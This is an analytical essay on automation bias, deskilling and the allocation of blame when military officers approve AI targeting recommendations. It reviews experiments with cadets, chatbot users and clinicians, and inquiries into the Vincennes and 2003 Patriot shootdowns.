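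The study with participants closest to real soldiers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), repeated this task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians largely ignored this difference.

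This is encouraging for armies, and training may be part of the reason. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice aircraft right, against 52% for the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which AI became far more familiar. The cadets were students answering a survey for a little course credit, and nobody was waiting for them to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and propose testing non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers next.

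They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the number of trials they analysed is about what we would expect if they had included every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. If so, the 45% includes trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

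None of these experiments tested errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. Participants gave their own answer first and then heard the machine's. In a targeting cell, the software usually marks the map before anyone looks at it, so an officer may never judge a flagged truck independently or notice an ambulance that the software missed.

Two other military studies found less deference. Participants in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. They relied on it to a reasonable degree, but it did not improve their detection at times of day when they were alert. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants considered a military dilemma with advice from a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of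 a computer", and nobody advised by the robot described following it blindly. People who defer may not realise or admit it, so these accounts are weak evidence of how participants actually used the advice. Still, people may reasonably be warier of a machine's advice on a moral question than on whether an aircraft is hostile.

### Better machines, less effort

There is reason to expect more automation bias when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This means that people are worse at catching the wrong answers an accurate machine does give. It doesn't mean that they make more mistakes overall, because an accurate machine gives them fewer wrong answers to accept.

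In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that people put less effort into checking an AI when they expect to find fewer errors. An officer who checks 100 recommendations can find about 20 errors if the software is right 80% of the time, but only about one for the same work if it is right 99% of the time. Dell'Acqua's formal model of this trade-off predicted that people working with a very good AI could get worse results than people working with a mediocre one, because they would stop paying attention.

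He tested the prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI, who stayed alert and became better at working with it.

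It doesn't follow that employers should buy worse software, because the better AI might have beaten both groups of recruiters if nobody had interfered with it. Collins (2024) asks in the title of a post, *Human-AI collaboration*, whether it is "better when the human is asleep at the wheel", and comparing the two groups cannot settle that. If so, an employer could remove the recruiter. An army that has promised to keep a person in the loop cannot do the same, so it has to worry about what that person is still doing. Officers might also stay more alert than recruiters, since any mistake they miss can kill people, however rare mistakes are.

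*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on mixed teams. According to MIT Sloan, it combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, though it could still do better than the person alone. For example, an officer who is right 85% of the time might reach 92% with software that is right 95% of the time. The software would make her more accurate, but the army would get more accurate results if it didn't let her overrule the software.

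Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse on decisions and when the AI was the stronger partner. They did better on creative tasks and when the person was stronger. A later experiment fits the finding about creative tasks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI. The teams with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text. But an advertisement has no single right answer that a partner could change to a wrong one. Identifying a rocket launcher is a decision, and we are assuming the software is better at it, so it has both of the features that went with worse results.

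Mixed teams can outperform people or machines alone, as Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues claim, but in experiments they usually don't. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined all predate today's models. Better models probably make the problem more common, since AI now outperforms people on more tasks.

### Cognitive surrender

Language models can explain their answers fluently, which older decision aids often could not. A fluent explanation might help people spot a mistake or lead them to accept it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task, such as a sum, but still works out the problem. They treat automation bias as particular errors, and surrender as a broader habit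 of dependence.

Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. Much stronger models now exist, but because the instructions determined which answers the chatbot gave, GPT-4o's age matters less than it would in a test of its abilities.

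In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 could consult the chatbot, and got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were more confident (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

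The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that it misled people.

People who consulted the chatbot showed some ability to tell good answers from bad, since they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and only 7.3% of its correct ones. By the override arithmetic given earlier, rejecting answers at these rates would improve on the machine's results only if the machine were right less than about 73% of the time, even if people replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one. If people were no more selective with a machine that is right 95% of the time, their overrides would make its results worse.

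In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made them less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%). This suggests that giving an officer more time will not be enough unless she uses it to question the answer. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

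Trained professionals can also rely too much on machines. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice can also discourage people from admitting they are unsure, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In a targeting cell, saying "I don't know" can mean asking for another picture or waiting to see what a truck does, so an officer who stops saying it loses some of her best ways of preventing a mistake.

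But the AI in that study was almost always wrong, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually correct. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and they accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

### Losing the skill

Officers who rely on software for long enough may become worse at catching its mistakes, which is the deskilling that Vallor feared. The best evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

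In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. If relying on AI caused this fall, experienced doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would have caught a few months earlier.

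The before-and-after design cannot establish the cause. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or been falling anyway. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found an association, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

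A Norwegian trial published in 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
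|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the researchers removed it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. This trial also lacked a comparison group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Trainees might have improved anyway over the year and a half between the first and last phases, so a flat result could hide some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

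Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients during the same months in which the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would not help an army much, because an officer whose software fails when the enemy jams communications is in the Polish doctors' position and has to manage without it at once.

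Officers who train with the software from the beginning may never acquire the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which left the reasoning to the student. By analogy, software that enlarges a picture of a truck may harm an officer's skill less than software that identifies the truck for her. None of these studies tested this on targeting.

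### Accepting wrong advice and ceasing to think

People can accept wrong advice without having stopped thinking, and the reverse is also possible, but discussions of automation often conflate the two. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people who gave in to the robot were 49% confident in their first answer and 48% confident in their final one. They may have stopped thinking, but they may also have decided, while still in doubt, to rely on a partner they thought was better. Conversely, someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was always right would make no mistakes, so researchers who counted only mistakes would not notice that she had stopped thinking.

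The evidence that people accept wrong advice is strong, because it comes from different tasks and from both simple decision aids and language models, but there is weaker evidence that they stop thinking. Shaw and Nave infer that people stop thinking largely from the way their accuracy followed the chatbot's, but the result would be the same if people read the chatbot's explanations carefully and found them convincing. The study of recruiters measured time and effort, which is more direct evidence, but the recruiters were judging résumés and had much less at stake than an officer does.

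The distinction matters for blame. An officer who studies the picture and wrongly agrees with the software has made a mistake, but she may have a good excuse. An officer who has stopped opening the pictures is more like the nurse who didn't read the label, and she is just as careless when the software is right.

An operator who approves strikes on the software's advice could still defend herself if she had deliberately adopted a rule of deferring to it. If she merely drifted into deferring, she will probably keep approving strikes after the software has begun to fail.

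## Experiments and testimony: who feels responsible, and whom others blame

Psychologists can measure how responsible people feel and how much others blame them, but neither measurement shows whether they are responsible, because that depends on the control and knowledge they had. An officer who has drifted into approving whatever the software recommends may deserve blame for a wrongful strike and feel hardly any guilt, while one who studies every picture may feel guilty for the rest of her life after killing a family because of an error she could not have seen. Both measurements still matter to an army, because someone who does not feel responsible may take less care, and an inquiry that blames the wrong person may leave the cause of the error uncorrected.

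### What the approver contributes

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) proposes measuring a person's causal responsibility by how much she contributes to the outcome beyond what the machine contributes. If the machine weighs errors much as she would, her share depends mainly on how her abilities compare with the machine's. A person in the loop can have the same share as a person on the loop, at least if timing doesn't matter.

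*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room with a very reliable alert system. An operator there would get the best results by always following the system, so the model puts her causal responsibility at zero. An officer who approves every truck the software marks is in the same position, since anyone who had seen the software's list could predict her approvals.

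The officer can still be morally responsible even if her score is zero. In a firing squad of ten, each soldier's shot may make no difference to whether the prisoner dies, yet most people would hold all ten responsible. The officer could also have refused, even if she never did. But a score of zero undermines the claim that her approval is a safeguard. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) likewise concludes that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee her a meaningful role.

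### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing things through one's own voluntary actions. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may give whatever answer makes them look good, so many researchers add an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap between them. People judge the gap to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when, for instance, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

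In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard used this measure on volunteers who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders, so they did not gain what the agents lost. If a kill chain works the same way, each person in it may feel that the killing was mostly someone else's act.

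Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared 38 junior cadets with 39 civilian students. Participants could earn money by giving another person a painful shock, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on an experimenter's orders. Civilians estimated a longer time between their action and its effect when they were obeying orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. The cadets' estimates did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

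The researchers conclude that the cadets had a reduced sense of agency even when they were free to choose. This conclusion is doubtful because they scored each estimate relative to the same person's average. A cadet who felt strongly in control in both conditions would score close to zero in both, and so would a cadet who felt little control in either. The result does show that orders made less difference to the cadets than to the civilians.

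A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The seniors, like the civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Among privates, the difference wasn't significant. The brain's early response to the tone was weaker under orders among junior cadets (7.7 microvolts, against 10.3 when they chose freely), but hardly changed among seniors. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training may strengthen the sense of agency. The study can't establish this because it compared different people at one time. However, the researchers found that cadets who left the academy had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, so the seniors' results can't be explained by cadets with a weak sense of agency dropping out.

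These experiments involved orders from people. Software that recommends a strike leaves the officer free to refuse, so its effect could be weaker. But the effect could grow if Sparrow and Henschke are right that a machine's advice gradually acquires the force of an order.

### From orders to advice

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested advice from a machine on 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators watching a radar display. If an enemy appeared and they did not attack, five allied soldiers would die. An attack would kill the enemy, but in the hard cases it also had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies, depending on how close they were.

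In one block of trials, the cadets had only a visual aid for judging distances. In another, a coloured scale also showed the risk to allies. In a third, the system recommended whether to attack, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. For example, a 30% chance of killing 20 allies is an expected loss of six, more than the five who would otherwise die, so the system would advise against attacking. Unlike the advisers in many experiments, which are wrong at random, this system always correctly identified the choice with lower expected losses.

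After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The ratings averaged 84 with the visual aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the last two did not differ significantly. Their decisions changed much less. They attacked in about 54% of the hard cases, and the level of help did not significantly affect how often they attacked. Across all trials, they chose the option with the lower expected losses 94% of the time with the visual aid and 96% with the recommendation.

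The cadets felt less responsible for decisions they would mostly have made anyway. A cadet who works out that attacking is wrong, and then gets the same answer from the system, has as much control and at least as much knowledge as before. If her sense of responsibility still falls, that feeling is a poor guide to how responsible she is. But the experiment was small and mainly tested a method. The cadets could also calculate the losses fairly easily, so the experiment is weak evidence about officers who depend on software for facts they cannot check.

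The researchers had expected the time estimates to be the better measure, but the estimates did not change significantly with the level of help. The real gap averaged 500 milliseconds, and the cadets judged it to be about 381 in the hard cases and 353 when attacking carried no risk. By the usual interpretation, they felt less agency when lives depended on their choice, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Salatino and colleagues note that other studies have also found differences between self-reports and time estimates, perhaps because self-reports reflect social context and time estimates reflect something more basic. The time estimates also concern the feeling of having caused a tone, which is very different from the feeling of having caused a death.

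People who feel less responsible may also behave worse. In the experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, although some may have chosen it for selfish reasons and blamed it afterwards. People who generally cared more about others used the AI more often than selfish people did, presumably because they would have felt worse about being mean without it. Similarly, the most conscientious officers in a targeting cell might be the most relieved to share the decision with software.

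### Whom other people blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An officer who approves software's recommendations seems likely to become a moral crumple zone, and experiments on blame can partly test that prediction.

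Some of the evidence comes from hypothetical car crashes. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked people to assign blame when a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, people blamed the machine about as much as the human (50 for the machine, 53 for the human). When one made an error and the other failed to intervene, people blamed the machine less than they blamed the human or a fully autonomous car. A wrongful strike on a machine's recommendation resembles the missed intervention, since the software errs and the officer fails to correct it.

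Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report four experiments with 1,801 people in all. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The human whose responsibility they rated worked with either an AI system or another person, and the story did not reveal which member of the team had caused the mistake. Some participants imagined themselves in the team and others judged an employee. On a scale from 0 to 100, they assigned that human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI:

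| Experiment | Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296 people) | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 (601 people) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | An employee | 64 | 55 |

People apparently thought the AI had less freedom to choose. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. Differences in how much of a mind people attributed to their teammate did not explain the effect.

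Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the rational answer, since nothing in the story pointed to either teammate. That would be right for two humans, but it gives the AI far too much if software cannot be morally responsible for anything, as nearly all the philosophers in this debate believe. On that view, it is odd that participants gave the AI a third or more of the responsibility. They may have meant that it caused part of the harm, or that its makers should answer for it. So the experiments show that people shift responsibility towards a human when her teammate is an AI, but not that they give her more than she deserves. Showing that would require a story in which she clearly could not have prevented the mistake.

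The fourth experiment also found that people with an AI teammate gave themselves about eight points less responsibility than they gave an employee in the same position. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* found a similar tendency in all three scenarios. An officer may therefore be surprised by how much other people blame her, even if everyone is sincere.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, comes closer to testing the crumple zone, because the experiments it describes varied how much control the human had.

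*In the loop, out of sync* reports a study in which 260 people read about a hospital AI triage system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died as a result. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The ratings were similar whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or could only intervene. Taking the nurse out of the loop altogether made a very large difference to the nurse's rating and a smaller one to the ratings of the IT staff and the board. The AI's rating stayed about the same throughout.

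A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the system didn't meet the conditions, people shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but there was no significant effect on how responsible they held the nurse.

These results support part of the crumple-zone prediction. Participants judged the nurse by the nurse's place in the process, and did not excuse the nurse when the system was badly designed. An army that gives an officer formal power to approve strikes may therefore expose her to blame, whether or not she can use that power well. The results do not support the rest of the prediction, that blaming the nurse protects the organisation, because participants also held the IT staff and the board to account for bad design. That effect was small, explaining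 about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants were also given facts about the design that an official inquiry might never give the public.

War differs from loans, cars and hospitals because killing in war can be lawful and people expect mistakes. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a version of Sparrow's example, in which an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. Some read that a human pilot dropped the bomb, others that an AI did. Respondents judged the act about equally wrong in both cases, so replacing the pilot with an AI did not make the bombing seem like an accident. Danaher expects people to look for someone to punish in this situation.

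People may not always blame a human. Kneer and Christen describe earlier research as mixed, with some studies finding that people judge machines more leniently than humans and others finding that they blame machines as much or more. They warn that people could blame an officer who is not at fault, but could also blame the robot and excuse a careless officer.

The public's view also matters less in a military investigation, where the judges are often other officers, who may have more sympathy for someone with a minute to decide. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets gave more weight than civilians did to whether a system had been extensively tested. Officers who share that attitude might accept reliance on well-tested software as a good excuse. But they might also apply the navy's strict rule that a captain answers for whatever happens to the ship.

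### Does the machine spare soldiers the guilt?

Moral injury is lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It can involve shame, social withdrawal, loss of faith and suicide. Clinicians distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear. Alexander quotes Scharre's suggestion that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons "bore the burden of killing". Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and argue that this makes replacing soldiers with machines ethically imperative.

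Alexander thinks the guilt may stay with the people who use the machines. The argument draws partly on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who denied a sharp line between user and tool. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say that the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. Alexander sees the same union between a Marine and a rifle. The Marine cannot control the bullet after firing, but still feels responsible for anyone it hits. A commander likewise feels responsible for what Marines do out of sight. Alexander expects operators to become "enmeshed" with autonomous weapons in the same way, and adds that soldiers already tend to treat the robots they work with as if they were human.

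The commander is a better comparison than the rifle, because Marines make their own decisions, while a rifle fires at the target the Marine chose. But a Marine who commits a crime can feel guilt for it and software cannot, so the commander of a machine may have nobody to share the guilt with. Alexander also draws on moral luck, the idea that people's moral standing can depend on results they did not control. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels something that a bystander does not, and people would think less of him if he didn't.

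Alexander offers a theory but no measurements from operators. The Belgian cadets seem to be evidence against it, since they felt less responsible when the system advised them. But they still rated their responsibility at 59 on a scale that went down to −100, and nobody had died. Advice could make an officer feel less responsible when she makes a decision but do nothing to protect her when she learns that the people in the house were a family.

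In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how that can feel. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos remembers telling the commander immediately that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

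No AI was involved, but Ramos was in much the same position as an officer with good software. Every source agreed, and most people would have trusted them. By the usual conditions for moral responsibility, Ramos had control but lacked knowledge, and had a good excuse for lacking it, yet still claimed responsibility. This is one person's memory, from an article in favor of keeping people in lethal decisions, and another officer might have blamed the snipers. But it does show that someone can feel fully responsible for a decision even when others, for good reasons, made it look obvious.

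Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but opposes letting it make the decision in close combat. Filler likewise wants leaders to bear the moral weight of killing, even when it is justified. An officer who feels that weight may examine the next picture more carefully, but she should not have to bear it merely because her name is on the approval.

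The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term "moral injury", defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. That definition fits an officer whose superiors gave her software they knew was flawed, left her a minute to check its output, and then told an inquiry that the decision had been hers.

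## Accident inquiries: who was blamed when people and automation failed together

If those superiors told an inquiry that the decision had been hers, the idea of the moral crumple zone predicts that many people would believe them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) drew the idea from civilian accidents in which people and automation failed together. Military accidents are a good test of it because official inquiries often record what the machine displayed, how long the crew had to decide, and whom the armed forces punished.

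### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and more than a third of its uranium core melted. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off a water supply, a relief valve had jammed open, and someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. No instrument showed the operators the reactor's water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error". A presidential commission described wider failings, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

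Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to France. The autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot, who needed to push the nose down, pulled it up until the plane stalled. At one point the wings met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the warnings and the crew's training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. One mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors.

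Designers, managers, regulators and software all had some control over these events, but the operators acted last and in plain view. Elish argues that rules and certification also push blame towards operators. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when the computer controls most of the flight. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching. If the autopilot meets that standard and the plane crashes, only the pilot can officially have failed.

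An accident in which the operator had little control and people blamed someone else would count against the idea of a moral crumple zone. Elish gives an example from the 1980s, when a software error made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the facts emerged slowly, that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the machine, unlike the reactor and the autopilot, did not perform as designed. These are sensible exceptions, but if every counterexample became an exception, nothing could refute the idea. The idea also applies only when the blame is misplaced, since an operator who had real control and neglected to use it is at fault. Elish is writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so newspapers could turn someone into a moral crumple zone even if no authority punished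 them.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the most advanced naval air-defence system of its day. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's recordings show that Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, as a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

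The mistake probably began with equipment that was awkward to use. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, in order to read its code, but his equipment kept accepting signals from the area near the airport instead of following the plane. Military aircraft also used the airport, and the equipment probably picked up a military code from one on the ground. A second operator then called out falling altitudes while his own screen showed the altitude rising. Navy medical staff suggested that this operator, under stress, had unconsciously made the data fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising Rogers on air threats said he had "no reason to doubt" his operators, and he passed the reported altitudes on without looking at the readout in front of him.

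The crew had about seven minutes between detecting the plane and deciding to fire. Rogers knew about it for roughly four of those minutes, while also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had less than a minute left once it came within ten miles. The large displays he was using could not show altitude. Still, the captain of a nearby frigate judged the plane no threat, and someone on the Vincennes jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial flight.

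The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. The crew trusted one another over a machine that had the correct altitude, which is the reverse of automation bias. The case supports deferring to machines about measurements, but Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and people had to make that judgment.

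The Navy's own later history, *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), attributes more of the error to Aegis. Cox writes that the system first labelled the airliner 4474, then relabelled it 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty did not list the relabelling as a cause, but his timeline gives Cox some support. It records an operator briefly calling up 4474 when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, the crew's mistake was easier to make than the inquiry suggested, even though Aegis, in Fogarty's words, "functioned as designed".

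The first leaks fitted Elish's prediction. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis. But Fogarty recommended no discipline, and when the general who commanded US forces in the region sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted that the crew had made mistakes but held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour.

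Crowe defended Rogers partly by arguing that a captain in battle cannot check every report and must rely on his team. An officer could offer the same defence for relying on software with a better record than any human team. However, the defence looks weaker if the inquiry also considers why the captain had so little time. Cox recounts that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, against standing orders, after its helicopter reported coming under fire from the gunboats. The Pentagon left this out of the first public version of the report. Some officers on other ships thought Rogers had caused the emergency himself.

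### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the more familiar mistake of trusting a machine that was wrong. On 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that a radar-homing missile was coming straight at them. They challenged it electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little other information about the airspace around them.

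The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes could have found the error by looking down, but nothing in front of the Patriot crew contradicted the machine. They could have waited, and the British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. A second opinion is worth much less if the same flaw can mislead both observers. An army that checks one AI system's target identifications against another's would face this problem if both systems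 were trained on the same data.

A system can also be extremely accurate even though many of its alarms are false. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have been right about 99.99% of friendly flights but would still have raised about four false alarms. Even if it had also detected all nine missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In fact, two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the system almost never mistook a plane for a missile would be much too confident when it reported a missile.

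The US military punished nobody for either shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence by the crew, and that officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed, but also listed Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles, its rules of engagement and its crews' training as contributing factors. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

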